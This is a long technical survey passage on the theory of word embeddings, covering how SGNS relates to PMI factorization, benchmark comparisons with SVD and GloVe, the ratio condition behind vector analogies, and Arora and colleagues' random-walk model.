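Vectors of d dimensions can fit the shifted PMI matrix exactly only if d is at least the matrix's rank, as Allen, Balažević and Hospedales (2018) point out in *What the Vec?*, and nothing in the definition of PMI keeps that rank low. Freyaldenhoven (2026), in *When Can We Work in Embedding Space?*, shows that taking the logarithm can raise the rank. If every document is a mixture of K topics and draws its words independently from that mixture, the table of ratios p(w, χ)/(p(w)p(χ)), with 1 subtracted from each, has rank K − 1. But the table of the ratios' logarithms, which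 SGNS tries to fit, generally has full rank, so an exact fit may need far more dimensions than the text has topics.

If an exact fit is impossible, some cells must be wrong, and the training sum determines which. Its derivative for one pair can be rewritten as

(A + B) · [σ(PMI(w, χ) − log k) − σ(x)].

The bracketed term is the error, and A + B is its weight. Levy and Goldberg described the weighting in words, and both Allen and colleagues and Freyaldenhoven give it exactly, in terms of probabilities, as p(w, χ) + k·p(w)p(χ). In the example above, the weight is 225. A rarer pair that occurs twice, with word counts of 100 and 500, has the same PMI of log 40 and the same target of 2.08. Its weight is only 2.25, so an equal error on the common pair pulls the vectors a hundred times as hard.

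The weighting favours the cells with the most reliable PMI estimates, which partly corrects PMI's tendency to exaggerate rare events. Under Fan's approximation, which assumes that pairs are independent draws, the standard error of an estimated PMI is roughly one over the square root of the pair count, or about 0.07 for 200 occurrences and 0.7 for two.

Ordinary least squares would map PMI rows to word vectors linearly, through the pseudo-inverse, so sums and differences of rows would carry over to the vectors. In SGNS the map is not linear, because the weights differ from word to word and the sigmoid σ flattens large values. Allen and Hospedales assume that it still approximately preserves sums. A proof about PMI rows therefore needs further evidence before it applies to word2vec.

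Levy and Goldberg measured how far SGNS ended from the best possible value of its training objective. At k = 5, the gap was 39% with 100 dimensions, 36% with 500 and 7% with 1,000. The number of dimensions is not the only factor, since at k = 15 the gap was under 8% even with 100. Truncated SVD of the SPPMI matrix missed the best value by about 95% at k = 5 for all three sizes. SVD gives every cell the same weight, and Levy and Goldberg suspect that the many zeros pull its solution towards an all-zero matrix.

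### Similarity and analogy scores

A poor fit to the training sum did not always mean poor vectors. Levy and Goldberg compared three kinds of vectors from the same 1.5 billion words of Wikipedia, with two context words on each side: SGNS and SVD vectors of 1,000 dimensions, and rows of the SPPMI table. Two of the tests, WordSim353 and MEN, measure how well the cosines between words agree with human ratings of similarity. The other two are analogy sets, scored with the multiplicative rule 3CosMul. These are the best results over k = 1, 5 and 15:

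| Test | SGNS | SPPMI rows | SVD |
|---|---|---|---|
| WordSim353 (rank correlation) | 0.666 | 0.687 | 0.691 |
| MEN (rank correlation) | 0.716 | 0.721 | 0.735 |
| Google analogies, % correct | 61.9 | 65.5 | 56.7 |
| Microsoft analogies, % correct | 62.7 | 46.6 | 44.8 |

SVD did slightly better than SGNS on similarity despite its much worse fit. SGNS beat SVD on both analogy sets, and it beat both alternatives by at least 16 points on the grammatical questions from Microsoft. Levy and Goldberg conjectured that the weighting was responsible. Grammatical analogies depend on very common context words such as *the*, *many* and *had*, and SGNS fits the cells of common words most closely.

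Later work gives this conjecture mixed support. *Matrix Factorization using Window Sampling and Negative Sampling for Improved Word Representations* (2016) introduced LexVec, which factorizes PPMI explicitly but gives frequent pairs more weight, as SGNS does. Salle and Villavicencio used LexVec for their experiments partly because it had outperformed SVD.

Allen and colleagues, however, got better analogy scores without weights. On text8, a 17-million-word sample of Wikipedia, vectors fitted to PMI by plain least squares answered 42.5% of the Google questions correctly, against 28.3% for vectors trained with the SGNS loss. Allen and colleagues filled the empty cells with −1, whereas Levy and Goldberg applied SVD to a table full of zeros. Weighting is not necessary for good analogy scores on a small corpus, but the experiment doesn't isolate its effect because the least-squares loss also removes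 the function σ.

### How much is due to settings

SGNS includes several adjustments that older count-based methods lacked, and Levy, Goldberg and Dagan suspected that these explained much of its success. Word2vec gives nearby words more weight and randomly drops some occurrences of frequent words. It also trains on several fake word pairs for each real one, sampling words for the fake pairs in proportion to their frequency raised to the 3/4 power. The three researchers applied each adjustment to the other methods where possible, built 672 sets of vectors from the same Wikipedia text and scored them on six similarity tests and two analogy sets.

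The table below shows their analogy scores with two context words on each side. The first number in each cell is the percentage correct with the adjustments off, and the second is the percentage after choosing the best settings on one half of the questions and testing on the other:

| Vectors | Google, 3CosAdd | Google, 3CosMul | Microsoft, 3CosAdd | Microsoft, 3CosMul |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPMI rows | 49.1 → 55.2 | 65.0 → 67.7 | 24.6 → 30.6 | 43.9 → 53.5 |
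| SVD | 45.2 → 55.4 | 49.8 → 59.1 | 35.7 → 40.8 | 41.2 → 46.8 |
| SGNS | 53.0 → 67.6 | 55.2 → 68.9 | 57.8 → 61.7 | 59.2 → 64.4 |
| GloVe | 44.2 → 64.9 | 46.5 → 66.6 | 52.9 → 54.0 | 57.6 → 59.1 |

Hyperparameter settings often mattered more than the choice of method. Tuning raised SGNS's score on the Google analogy set by about 14 points, and without the adjustments, rows of the PPMI matrix scored higher than SGNS under 3CosMul. No method was consistently best on word similarity. Levy and colleagues concluded that embeddings have no general advantage over count-based vectors.

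That conclusion is too strong for analogies by addition and subtraction. Even after tuning, SGNS scored higher than PPMI rows under 3CosAdd, by 12 points on the Google set and 31 on the Microsoft set. In Levy and Goldberg's earlier comparison, PPMI nearly tied SGNS on the Microsoft questions under 3CosMul because its contexts recorded each neighbour's position as well as its identity, while SGNS had only the words. Position is useful for grammar, and without it PPMI fell 11 points behind.

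Two of the individual adjustments come straight from the theory's equation, so they also test the theory. Smoothing context frequencies with the 3/4 power transferred well, raising PPMI's best Microsoft score by 9 points with little risk for any method. Subtracting log k did not transfer, since using k above 1 improved the best SGNS scores by two or three points but lowered scores by 6 to 9 points for PPMI rows and about 14 for SVD.

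One reason is that SPPMI discards every value below log k, whereas SGNS keeps it as a negative target. Another is that k has two effects in SGNS besides shifting the target, and the formula for the optimum includes only the shift. A larger k improves the estimate of the average over fake pairs. Through the weight p(w, χ) + k·p(w)p(χ), it also gives more influence to pairs that seldom or never occur together.

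### Why word and context vectors differ

Some theories, including Arora and colleagues' random-walk model, give each word a single vector, so that v(w) = c(w). This is convenient because the PMI table is usually symmetric. But the inner product of a vector with itself is never negative, so a single vector cannot reproduce a word's PMI with itself when that PMI is negative. This happens when the word appears twice within a few words less often than chance predicts, and many words rarely repeat that closely.

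If each word's context vector equals its word vector, and W is the matrix whose rows are these vectors, then the matrix of inner products is WWᵀ. This matrix has no negative eigenvalues, because for any vector z, zᵀWWᵀz is the squared length of Wᵀz and so cannot be negative. A PMI matrix with negative eigenvalues therefore has no exact factorization of this form.

PMI matrices built from real text have many negative eigenvalues. Assylbekov and Takhanov (2019), in *Context Vectors are Reflections of Word Vectors in Half the Dimensions*, computed the eigenvalues for two Wikipedia samples, with vocabularies of 11,815 and 29,145 words. In both, the eigenvalues were spread roughly symmetrically around zero, with slightly more weight on the positive side.

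Allen and colleagues show what the best least-squares solution looks like instead. Keep the d eigenvalues λ₁, …, λ_d with the largest absolute values, and let uᵢ(w) be the entry for word w in the i-th eigenvector. Then set

vᵢ(w) = √|λᵢ| · uᵢ(w) and cᵢ(w) = sign(λᵢ) · vᵢ(w).

A word's context vector is its word vector with the sign flipped in every coordinate that corresponds to a negative eigenvalue. For example, two words might often appear next to each other but seldom near themselves, with a PMI of 2 for the pair and −1 for each word with itself. The eigenvalues of this 2 × 2 table are 1 and −3. The word vectors are (0.71, 1.22) and (0.71, −1.22), and flipping the sign of the second coordinate turns each into the other. Each word's context vector is therefore the other word's word vector, as expected when words appear near each other more than near themselves.

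If about half the large eigenvalues are negative, about half the coordinates should have opposite signs in a word's vector and its context vector. Assylbekov and Takhanov built this into SGNS by choosing the sign of each coordinate at random before training and learning only one vector per word, which halved the number of parameters. On the larger corpus, the score on the Google analogy test fell from 55.8% to 51.6%, and the score on the Microsoft test rose from 41.0% to 42.9%.

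Because of this difference, the inner product of two word vectors, v(w)·v(w′), is not their words' PMI. It counts the negative eigenvalues as if they were positive. Forcing the word and context vectors to be equal may still have little effect on analogy scores. In Allen and colleagues' least-squares experiment, it lowered accuracy only from 42.5% to 41.1%. The assumption that they are equal is false as a description of the PMI table, but a theory built on it may still predict analogies.

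### What the factorization does not explain

Even an exact factorization does not determine the vectors uniquely. For any invertible d × d matrix M, replacing every word vector v by Mᵀv and every context vector c by M⁻¹c leaves all the inner products v·c unchanged. Equal offsets between word vectors stay equal, but the angles between word vectors can change greatly, and the analogy test depends on those angles.

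SVD produces UΣVᵀ, which can be split into word vectors UΣ and context vectors V, or into word vectors U√Σ and context vectors V√Σ. Both splits multiply back to the same matrix, but they perform differently. Levy, Goldberg and Dagan compared them on similarity tests, with two context words on each side and the other adjustments off, and the first averaged 0.551 and the second 0.611. They had no theoretical explanation for the difference.

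Any table can be factorized. Given enough dimensions, SVD will find word and context vectors that reproduce even an n × n table of random numbers, but nothing would make the offset from *man* to *king* equal the one from *woman* to *queen*. For SGNS vectors at the exact optimum, the two offsets can be equal only if the PMI row of *king* minus that of *man* equals the row of *queen* minus that of *woman*. Levy and Goldberg's derivation holds for any set of counts, so it cannot explain why the counts from ordinary text should come close to satisfying this equation.

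## Equal ratios of co-occurrence probabilities and equal vector offsets

PMI(w, χ) is log p(χ|w) − log p(χ). When we subtract the PMI row of *man* from that of *woman*, log p(χ) cancels and leaves the logarithm of a ratio, p(χ|*woman*)/p(χ|*man*). The rows of the four royal words therefore have equal differences exactly when

p(χ|*woman*)/p(χ|*man*) = p(χ|*queen*)/p(χ|*king*)

for every context word χ. This is the ratio condition. For the general analogy "a is to a* as b is to b*", it is p(χ|a*)/p(χ|a) = p(χ|b*)/p(χ|b). If *he* is four times rarer near *woman* than near *man*, it must also be four times rarer near *queen* than near *king*. Rearranging the equation gives p(χ|*king*)/p(χ|*man*) = p(χ|*queen*)/p(χ|*woman*), so one condition covers both the step from male to female and the step from commoner to royal.

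### How GloVe starts from ratios

The interest in ratios goes back to the GloVe paper. Pennington and colleagues compared the neighbours of *ice* and *steam* in a corpus of six billion words:

| | solid | gas | water | fashion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| p(χ given *ice*) | 0.00019 | 0.000066 | 0.0030 | 0.000017 |
| p(χ given *steam*) | 0.000022 | 0.00078 | 0.0022 | 0.000018 |
| Ratio | 8.9 | 0.085 | 1.36 | 0.96 |

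*Water* is about sixteen times as common near *ice* as *solid* is, but it is also common near *steam*, so it does little to distinguish the two. The ratio is far above 1 for *solid*, far below 1 for *gas*, and close to 1 both for *water*, which goes with both words, and for *fashion*, which goes with neither. Pennington and colleagues concluded that word vectors should encode ratios, and looked for a function F that would recover them:

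F(v(i), v(j), c(χ)) = p(χ|i)/p(χ|j).

Very many functions could do this, so they narrowed the choice in steps. Vector spaces are linear, so they let F depend on the two words only through the difference v(i) − v(j). The ratio is a single number, so they let F act on the inner product of this difference with c(χ). They then required F to turn differences into quotients:

F((v(i) − v(j))·c(χ)) = F(v(i)·c(χ)) / F(v(j)·c(χ)).

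The exponential function does this, which gives v(w)·c(χ) = log p(χ|w) = log X(w, χ) − log X(w), where X(w) is the sum of w's counts. The last term doesn't depend on χ, so a bias for w can absorb it. Adding a bias for χ makes words and contexts interchangeable again, and the result is GloVe's equation:

v(w)·c(χ) + bias(w) + bias(χ) = log X(w, χ).

Such a model is log-bilinear, because apart from the biases the logarithm of the count is linear in each of the two vectors.

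Arora and colleagues object that this argument assumes the linear structure it should explain. Pennington and colleagues chose a model in which differences between vectors correspond to ratios, so it is unsurprising that differences between GloVe vectors encode them. The objection is correct, and the assumption enters when F is required to depend only on v(i) − v(j). F then almost has to be exponential, because the ratio of i to j times the ratio of j to l is the ratio of i to l, while the corresponding vector differences add.

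The objection is weaker for SGNS. Nobody designed its training around ratios, yet its optimum is PMI, and differences of PMI are logarithms of ratios. Even GloVe's design only connects a word pair's offset to that pair's ratios. Two pairs get the same offset only if their ratios match in the text, and the choice of F doesn't affect whether they match.

Arora and colleagues' second objection, which also applies to SGNS, is that the fit is poor. When they fitted vectors to PMI, the average error was 17%, with frequent pairs weighted more heavily. The squared distance between b* and the point a* − a + b involves six inner products between different words, and the best and second-best answers are usually close together. Errors of this size could therefore easily produce the wrong answer.

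### Why equal ratios mean equal offsets

Ethayarajh, Duvenaud and Hirst (2018), in *Towards Understanding Linear Word Analogies*, call the link between ratios and analogies the Pennington conjecture. They point out that it had neither a derivation nor empirical support, and they prove it for SGNS vectors that fit the shifted PMI table exactly. For such vectors,

(v(a*) − v(a))·c(χ) = [PMI(a*, χ) − log k] − [PMI(a, χ) − log k] = log [p(χ|a*)/p(χ|a)].

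The shift log k cancels, so the number of negative samples has no effect on the result. The same equation holds for b and b*. Subtracting the first from the second gives

c(χ)·e = r(χ),

where e is the offset error, (v(b*) − v(b)) − (v(a*) − v(a)), and

r(χ) = log [p(χ|b*)/p(χ|b)] − log [p(χ|a*)/p(χ|a)].

The vector r, with one entry for each context word, is the ratio residual. It is zero exactly when the ratio condition holds.

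If the offsets are equal, then e = 0, so every r(χ) is zero and the ratio condition holds. Conversely, if every r(χ) is zero, then e is orthogonal to every context vector. When the context vectors span the d-dimensional space, only the zero vector is orthogonal to all of them, so e = 0 and the offsets are equal.

The spanning assumption is mild, since there are usually hundreds of times as many context vectors as dimensions. Ethayarajh and colleagues also assume that SGNS draws its random words in proportion to their frequency. The proof works without this assumption, because the effect of word2vec's rule, which raises frequencies to the 3/4 power, also cancels.

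The condition is slightly looser for GloVe. If the fit is exact, c(χ)·e equals r(χ) plus a constant from the biases and the frequencies of the four words. The offsets can therefore be equal even if the two ratios differ by a factor, as long as that factor is the same for every context word and the biases account for it.

The proof's demanding assumption is that the vectors fit the co-occurrence data exactly. Real embeddings do not, so they need a version of the proof that allows for errors.

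### A worked example

The following invented table shows how often four context words occur among every 10,000 neighbours of *man*, *woman*, *king* and *queen*:

| χ | man | woman | king | queen | woman/man | queen/king | residual r(χ) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| he | 200 | 50 | 240 | 60 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0 |
| dress | 2 | 10 | 1 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 0 |
| crown | 1 | 1 | 40 | 40 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| reign | 1 | 1 | 60 | 30 | 1 | 0.5 | −0.69 |

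The first three rows satisfy the ratio condition even though the probabilities are very different. *Crown* is 40 times as common near *king* as near *man*, and 40 times as common near *queen* as near *woman*. If these were the only context words, exact vectors for the four words would form a parallelogram.

*Reign* violates the condition. In this table, the word is half as common near *queen* as near *king*, because many queens were the wives of kings and never ruled, but it is equally rare near *man* and *woman*. The residual is log 0.5 − log 1 = −0.69, so an exact fit can no longer give equal offsets.

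Real text must contain many such words. *Bee* occurs near *queen* much more than near *king*, for reasons unrelated to sex. Arora and colleagues illustrate the condition with *he*, *Henry*, *dress* and *Elizabeth*, each of which occurs more often with the word for the same sex in both pairs. But England has had many kings called Henry, so the king-to-queen ratio for *Henry* is probably much higher than the man-to-woman ratio, even though both are above 1.

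### From the residual to the offset error

Let C be the n × d matrix whose rows are the context vectors. The equations c(χ)·e = r(χ) then become Ce = r, which has n equations but only d unknowns. With an exact fit, they all hold at once. With fewer dimensions they generally can't, and the least-squares solution is

e = C⁺r,

where C⁺ is the pseudo-inverse of C. This formula is exact for word vectors from plain least squares and only approximate for SGNS, whose map from PMI rows to vectors is not linear.

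To see what the pseudo-inverse does, we can give the four context words vectors in two dimensions: (−1, 0) for *he*, (1, 0) for *dress*, and (0, 1) for both *crown* and *reign*. The first coordinate separates male from female contexts, and the second marks royal ones. For this matrix, C⁺ turns a column of four values into

( (*dress* − *he*)/2, (*crown* + *reign*)/2 ).

The logarithms of the *woman*/*man* ratios are −1.39, 1.61, 0 and 0, so the offset from *man* to *woman* is (1.50, 0). The offset from *king* to *queen* is (1.50, −0.35). The offset error is (0, −0.35), and the two offsets are 13 degrees apart. Because *crown* and *reign* share a context vector, the fit gives both the average of their two values. Only half of the residual of −0.69 therefore appears in the word vectors, and the other half becomes reconstruction error.

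What happens to a residual therefore depends on the residuals of similar context words:

| r(*crown*) | r(*reign*) | Offset error | Angle between offsets |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.69 | (0, −0.35) | 13° |
| −0.69 | −0.69 | (0, −0.69) | 25° |
| 0.69 | −0.69 | (0, 0) | 0° |

In the last row, two of the four context words violate the ratio condition, but the offsets are still equal. In low-dimensional space, equal offsets require only that r be at right angles to each of the d columns of C. This is a much weaker condition than r = 0, which imposes a separate condition for each of the n context words. As the middle row shows, if all the words to do with ruling favour *king* over *queen* in the same way, their residuals add up instead of cancelling, and reducing the number of dimensions doesn't remove them.

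A theory that traces analogies to co-occurrence must therefore explain either why the residual is small or why the projection C⁺ removes most of it. Arora and colleagues expect large deviations from the ratio condition, and their random-walk model relies on projection to reduce them. In *On the Emergence of Linear Analogies in Word Embeddings* (2025), Korchinski, Bahri and colleagues instead describe words by independent attributes, so the ratio condition holds exactly until they add noise.

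### Measurements on real text

How closely real text satisfies the condition is an empirical question, and Korchinski and colleagues were still asking it in 2025. The available measurements are mostly indirect. Torii, Maeda and Hidaka (2024), in *Distributional hypothesis as isomorphism between word-word co-occurrence and analogical parallelograms*, tested whether analogies are already present in the counts. They counted word pairs in 2.9 billion words of Wikipedia, with five context words on each side, and ran the Google analogy test on the rows of the table. To keep the calculations manageable, they restricted the table and the possible answers to 1,487 words, and then to 10,072. The SVD vectors have 300 dimensions:

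| Vectors | % correct, 1,487 words | % correct, 10,072 words |
|---|---|---|
| Raw counts | under 6 | about 5 |
| Logarithms of counts | 40 | 35 |
| Logarithms of counts, SVD | 61 | 50 |
| PPMI | 54 | 54 |
| PPMI, SVD | 55 | 51 |
| word2vec, restricted vocabulary | 38 | 40 |
| word2vec, full corpus | 75 | 69 |

The step from raw counts to logarithms matters for the ratio condition because subtracting rows of log counts gives the logarithms of the ratios between counts, whereas subtracting rows of raw counts gives their differences. Wherever all the counts are positive, log-count rows have the same ratio residual as PMI rows, apart from a constant for each word. We would expect the rise from under 6% to 40% if related pairs had similar ratios but not similar differences.

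Torii and colleagues have another explanation, however. Very common context words such as *the* dominate the cosine between rows of raw counts, and taking logarithms reduces their influence. This would improve the scores even if the ratios matched no better than the differences. The residual alone also cannot explain why PPMI rows beat log-count rows by 14 points with the smaller vocabulary, since the two kinds of row differ mainly in how they treat rare pairs and in what dominates the cosine. Reducing the number of dimensions with SVD added 21 points for log counts but only one for PPMI, so it does not help every kind of row.

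The experiment is better evidence about the role of training. On the restricted vocabulary, SVD of the log counts scored higher than word2vec. Torii and colleagues had trained word2vec, in the variant that predicts a word from its neighbours, on artificial text generated from the same statistics. A network they trained directly on the conditional probabilities, without negative sampling, scored between 56% and 60%. Negative sampling is therefore not necessary for analogies, although word2vec trained on the whole corpus had the highest score.

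Torii and colleagues also worked out exactly when the counts form parallelograms in a toy corpus they built. It has 24 three-word sentences, such as "king wear tie", whose eight subjects differ in sex, royalty and number. They proved that the raw count rows of the eight subjects form a parallelepiped, the three-dimensional version of a parallelogram, if and only if each object is equally likely with each of the four subjects that go with it. *Tie*, for instance, must occur equally often with all four male subjects. When they gave the sentences random probabilities, the rows no longer formed this shape. Because the condition is on raw counts, it fails if *tie* occurs less often with *king* than with *man*, even if only because the text mentions kings less often. The ratio condition uses conditional probabilities, so it doesn't depend on how common the four words are.

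In *Contrastive Loss is All You Need to Recover Analogies as Parallel Lines*, Ri, Lee and Verma (2023) came closer to a direct test. They trained vectors by pulling words that occur together towards each other and pushing other words away. They showed that, for this model, offsets are parallel if the differences p(χ|a*) − p(χ|a) equal the differences p(χ|b*) − p(χ|b) multiplied by the same constant for every χ. They then computed both sets of differences from Wikipedia for the BATS analogies and measured the cosine between them. The cosines were clearly higher for true analogies than for shuffled pairs or random words, so part of the match depends on the correct pairing and not just on the categories.

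The absolute cosine varied widely between analogies. It was 0.99 for *prevent*, *preventing*, *follow* and *following*, and 0.97 for *refer*, *referred*, *agree* and *agreed*. It was below 0.001 for *guitar*, *string*, *church* and *altar*, and for *monkey*, *infant*, *fox* and *cub*. Ri and colleagues suggest that the analogies with low values have unclear relations.

Vector addition and subtraction also found the correct word more often when the counts matched. In 210 analogies, the two lists had an absolute cosine of at least 0.9 and nearly equal lengths, which should produce a parallelogram. The correct word was nearest to the fourth corner in 65% of these analogies, compared with 27% of all the analogies.

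However, these results concern differences between probabilities, and the ratio condition is a separate requirement. In the invented table, the differences for *he* are −150 and −180, and those for *dress* are 8 and 4. The ratios match exactly, but no single constant turns the first difference into the second for both words. The cosine between the two lists of differences is still 0.99, even with *reign* included, because the differences for *he* are much larger than the others. A high cosine in the test by Ri and colleagues may likewise reflect a few very common context words, whereas the ratio residual gives every context word the same weight.

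Measuring the residual is difficult because many ratios are undefined. *Are Models Biased on Text without Gender-related Language?* (2024) reports that only 42% of the words in the Pile, a large collection of text for training language models, occur near both *he* and *she*. Another 24% occur near *he* but not *she*, and 2% near *she* but not *he*, so their ratios are zero or infinite. The remaining 32% occur near neither. Some of the imbalance between the pronouns may come from Spanish text, where *he* is a verb form. The problem must be worse for *king* and *queen*, which are less common than *he* and *she*.

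Even where all four counts are positive, random variation can look like a violation of the ratio condition. Under Fan's approximation, the variance of an estimated PMI is about one divided by the pair count. The residual combines four such estimates, so if their errors are independent, its standard deviation is roughly

√(1/N₁ + 1/N₂ + 1/N₃ + 1/N₄),

where N₁ to N₄ are the numbers of times the context word occurs with each of the four words. With ten occurrences each, this is 0.63, nearly as large as the residual for *reign* in the example. With a hundred each, it is 0.2. Most positive counts in a real table are small, so an unweighted average of squared residuals over all context words would largely measure sampling noise. To estimate how far the text itself departs from the condition, a study would have to use only frequent context words or subtract the variance expected from chance.

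## The random-walk model of text

In real text, the ratio condition holds only roughly, and word vectors fit the co-occurrence counts only roughly. Arora and colleagues set out to explain why analogies still work despite both kinds of error. The published version, *A Latent Variable Model Approach to PMI-based Word Embeddings* (2016), has two parts. In the first, they describe a random process that could produce text and derive from it that inner products of word vectors approximate PMI, even in few dimensions. Levy and Goldberg's derivation needs enough dimensions to fit every cell of the table. In the second part, Arora and colleagues assume that the ratio condition holds with some noise and argue that compressing the counts into d dimensions removes most of that noise.

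### How the model produces text

The model writes one word at a time. At each step there is a discourse vector c, a point on the unit sphere in d dimensions that represents what the text is currently about. Each word has a fixed vector v(w), and the next word is w with probability

p(w|c) = exp(v(w)·c) / Z(c).

The normalizer Z(c) is the sum of exp(v(w)·c) over all n words, and dividing by it makes the probabilities total 1. The discourse vector then takes a small random step, and the process repeats. The model has no separate context vectors.

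Suppose c points in a direction related to cooking. *Oven* and *flour* are then both likely, because their vectors point roughly the same way as c. Since c moves slowly, they may well appear within a few words of each other. The model does not include grammar or word order.

Arora and colleagues assume that over a long text c visits every part of the sphere equally often, and that each step is at most ε/√d long, for some small ε. Occasional longer steps are harmless because few co-occurring words have one between them. They also assume isotropy, meaning that the word vectors are spread evenly over all directions. In the strict version of the model, each word vector is a random Gaussian vector, which has no preferred direction, multiplied by a random scale s that never exceeds a constant such as 5. Its length is then about s√d. The lengths must vary because some words are much more common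 than others.

### From the random walk to PMI

The probability that w and w′ appear next to each other is the average, over all positions c and all next positions c′, of

exp(v(w)·c)/Z(c) × exp(v(w′)·c′)/Z(c′).

The normalizing sums make this average hard to calculate, because each depends on all n word vectors. Isotropy removes this difficulty by making the sums nearly constant. For a fixed c, the inner product of c with a random word vector of scale s is Gaussian with variance s², so the expected value of exp(v(w)·c) is exp(s²/2), regardless of c's direction. Z(c) is a sum of n such terms, and with tens of thousands of words their random variations largely cancel. Arora and colleagues prove that for nearly every c, Z(c) is within a relative error of about 1/√n of a constant Z, ignoring logarithmic factors.

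We can also replace c′ with c. The vector v(w′) is at most about 5√d long and the step at most ε/√d, so the inner product changes by no more than about 5ε. This leaves

p(w, w′) ≈ (1/Z²) × the average of exp((v(w) + v(w′))·c).

In many dimensions, the inner product of a fixed vector u with a random point on the unit sphere is nearly Gaussian, with mean 0 and variance ‖u‖²/d. If X is Gaussian with mean 0 and variance σ², the average of exp(X) is exp(σ²/2). With u = v(w) + v(w′), this gives

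log p(w, w′) ≈ ‖v(w) + v(w′)‖²/(2d) − 2 log Z.

The same calculation for a single word gives

log p(w) ≈ ‖v(w)‖²/(2d) − log Z.

To get PMI, we subtract the two single-word logarithms from the joint one. The terms in log Z and the squared lengths cancel, and the result is

PMI(w, w′) ≈ v(w)·v(w′)/d.

For example, let d = 300, and let two words have vectors of squared length 600 with a cosine of 0.5, and therefore an inner product of 300. The squared length of the sum is 600 + 600 + 2 × 300 = 1,800. Leaving out log Z, the joint logarithm is 1,800/600 = 3 and each single-word logarithm is 600/600 = 1. The PMI is 3 − 1 − 1 = 1, so the words occur together 2.7 times as often as they would by chance. A word's frequency depends only on the length of its vector, so a word whose vector has squared length 1,800 would be e², or 7.4, times as common as either of these two.

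The error in these formulas is of order 1/√n + 1/d + ε, again ignoring logarithmic factors. That is small compared with log p(w, w′), but many PMI values are close to zero, and for them the error can be as large as the PMI itself.

For windows of q words, Arora and colleagues add the logarithm of the number of word pairs in a window, log(q(q − 1)/2), to the PMI formula. They compare this constant to the shift in Levy and Goldberg's result, but the resemblance is superficial. Their constant appears because they count a pair at every position in the window, and it vanishes if p(w, w′) is defined as a share of all pairs. Levy and Goldberg's shift, log k, comes from negative sampling, so changing this definition does not remove it.

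The formulas can't hold for very common words. If we set w′ = w, they give p(w, w) ≈ p(w)⁴Z². A word cannot follow itself more often than it occurs, so p(w)⁴Z² can be at most p(w), and p(w) can be at most Z^(−2/3). Because the word probabilities add to 1, Z must equal the sum of exp(‖v(w)‖²/(2d)) over all words, which is at least n. In a vocabulary of 68,430 words, the size Arora and colleagues used, no word could then account for more than about one in every 1,700 words of text, but *the* accounts for roughly one in every 20 words of English. The approximation fails because when c points towards a very common word, that word dominates Z(c), which is then far from constant. Arora and colleagues remark that words like *the* may not fit the model.

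### A training method, and links to GloVe and word2vec

The model also suggests how to learn the vectors. If the counts X(w, w′) behave like random draws from the model's probabilities, the most likely vectors approximately minimise the sum over all word pairs of

X(w, w′) · (log X(w, w′) − ‖v(w) + v(w′)‖² − C)²,

where C is a constant and the vectors have absorbed the factor 2d. Arora and colleagues call this objective SN, for "squared norm". In practice they cap the weight X(w, w′) at a value such as 100. A second objective fits v(w)·v(w′) to PMI in the same way.

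Expanding the squared norm gives ‖v(w)‖² + ‖v(w′)‖² + 2v(w)·v(w′). This is GloVe's equation, with squared lengths in place of the learned biases.

The other variant of word2vec, CBOW, predicts a word from the average of its neighbours' vectors. The random-walk model justifies this averaging if Z(c) is constant. The most probable discourse vector for a short run of words then points in the same direction as the sum of their vectors, so the average of the neighbours' vectors is, up to its length, the best guess at the current topic.

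### The argument about analogies

Nothing in the random walk produces analogies. In the strict version, the vectors of *man*, *woman*, *king* and *queen* are four independent random draws, so the two offsets would be almost at right angles. The analogy argument therefore needs a further assumption, the ratio condition with noise. For every word pair (a, a*) in a relation such as male–female, Arora and colleagues suppose that

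log [p(χ|a*)/p(χ|a)] = log ν(χ) + ζ(χ).

The function ν is the same for every pair in the relation, but the noise ζ differs from pair to pair and may be large.

According to the PMI formula, the left side is approximately v(χ)·(v(a*) − v(a))/d. Let V be the n × d matrix whose rows are the word vectors. The equations for all n context words then become

V(v(a*) − v(a)) = d log ν + noise,

where the noise combines dζ with the error of the PMI formula. This has the form of a linear regression with n data points and d unknown coefficients, which are the coordinates of the offset. The pseudo-inverse gives the solution:

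v(a*) − v(a) = V⁺(d log ν) + V⁺(noise).

The term V⁺(d log ν) is the same for every pair, so it is the direction of the relation. The offsets are nearly parallel if the other term is small by comparison.

Two conditions keep the noise small after the pseudo-inverse is applied. First, the smallest singular value of V must be at least c₁√n for some constant c₁, because the pseudo-inverse divides by the singular values and would magnify noise along a very weak direction. For comparison, the root mean square of the singular values is √n, since the rows of V have an average squared length of d. Second, the noise must not be aligned with V. Its inner product with each of V's d left singular vectors must be at most c₂/√n times the noise's length, about what one would expect of a random list of n numbers. A third, milder condition limits the length of individual word vectors.

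The columns of V span a space of only d dimensions, and the pseudo-inverse discards everything outside it. By the condition on alignment, the noise inside that space has at most c₂√(d/n) times the length of the whole. The pseudo-inverse then shrinks this remainder by a factor of at least c₁√n. It shrinks the signal, d log ν, by about √n as well, but the signal loses nothing to the discarded dimensions. The noise therefore falls relative to the signal by a factor of about

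(c₂/c₁) · √(d/n).

With d = 300 and n = 68,430, √(d/n) is 0.066. If both constants were 1, noise as large as the signal would shrink to about 7% of the signal's size, because the noise is spread over 68,430 directions and only 300 of them are kept.

Arora and colleagues thus derive the PMI formula from the random walk, and the noise reduction from the conditions on V and the noise. They assume the ratio condition. They also assume that log ν is better aligned with V than the noise is, since otherwise the pseudo-inverse would remove log ν as thoroughly as the noise. This is plausible for a relation like male–female, because thousands of words lean towards one sex or the other, so a good fit to the counts would use some of its 300 dimensions for the difference. But real deviations from the ratio condition can be systematic too, like those of words to do with ruling, and the pseudo-inverse keeps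 any pattern that the vectors also encode.

The two parts of the theory also fit together imperfectly. If the PMI formula were exact, the log ratios for any word pair would equal V times the offset, divided by d. They would lie entirely within the space spanned by the columns of V, so there would be no noise outside that space for the pseudo-inverse to discard. The pseudo-inverse can therefore help only to the extent that real text departs from the random-walk model. The analogy argument works better as a claim about vectors fitted by least squares to irregular counts, which only requires the PMI formula to hold approximately.

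### Tests on Wikipedia

Arora and colleagues trained vectors on the English Wikipedia of March 2015, which had about 3 billion words. They dropped words that occurred fewer than 1,000 times, leaving a vocabulary of 68,430 words, and counted neighbours up to ten words away on each side. For comparison, they trained GloVe, CBOW and skip-gram vectors on the same text.

"A Latent Variable Model Approach to PMI-based Word Embeddings" tests the normalizing sum Z(c) by calculating it for 1,000 random discourse vectors. Most values were within 10% of the mean. Other embeddings showed the same concentration, especially GloVe and CBOW.

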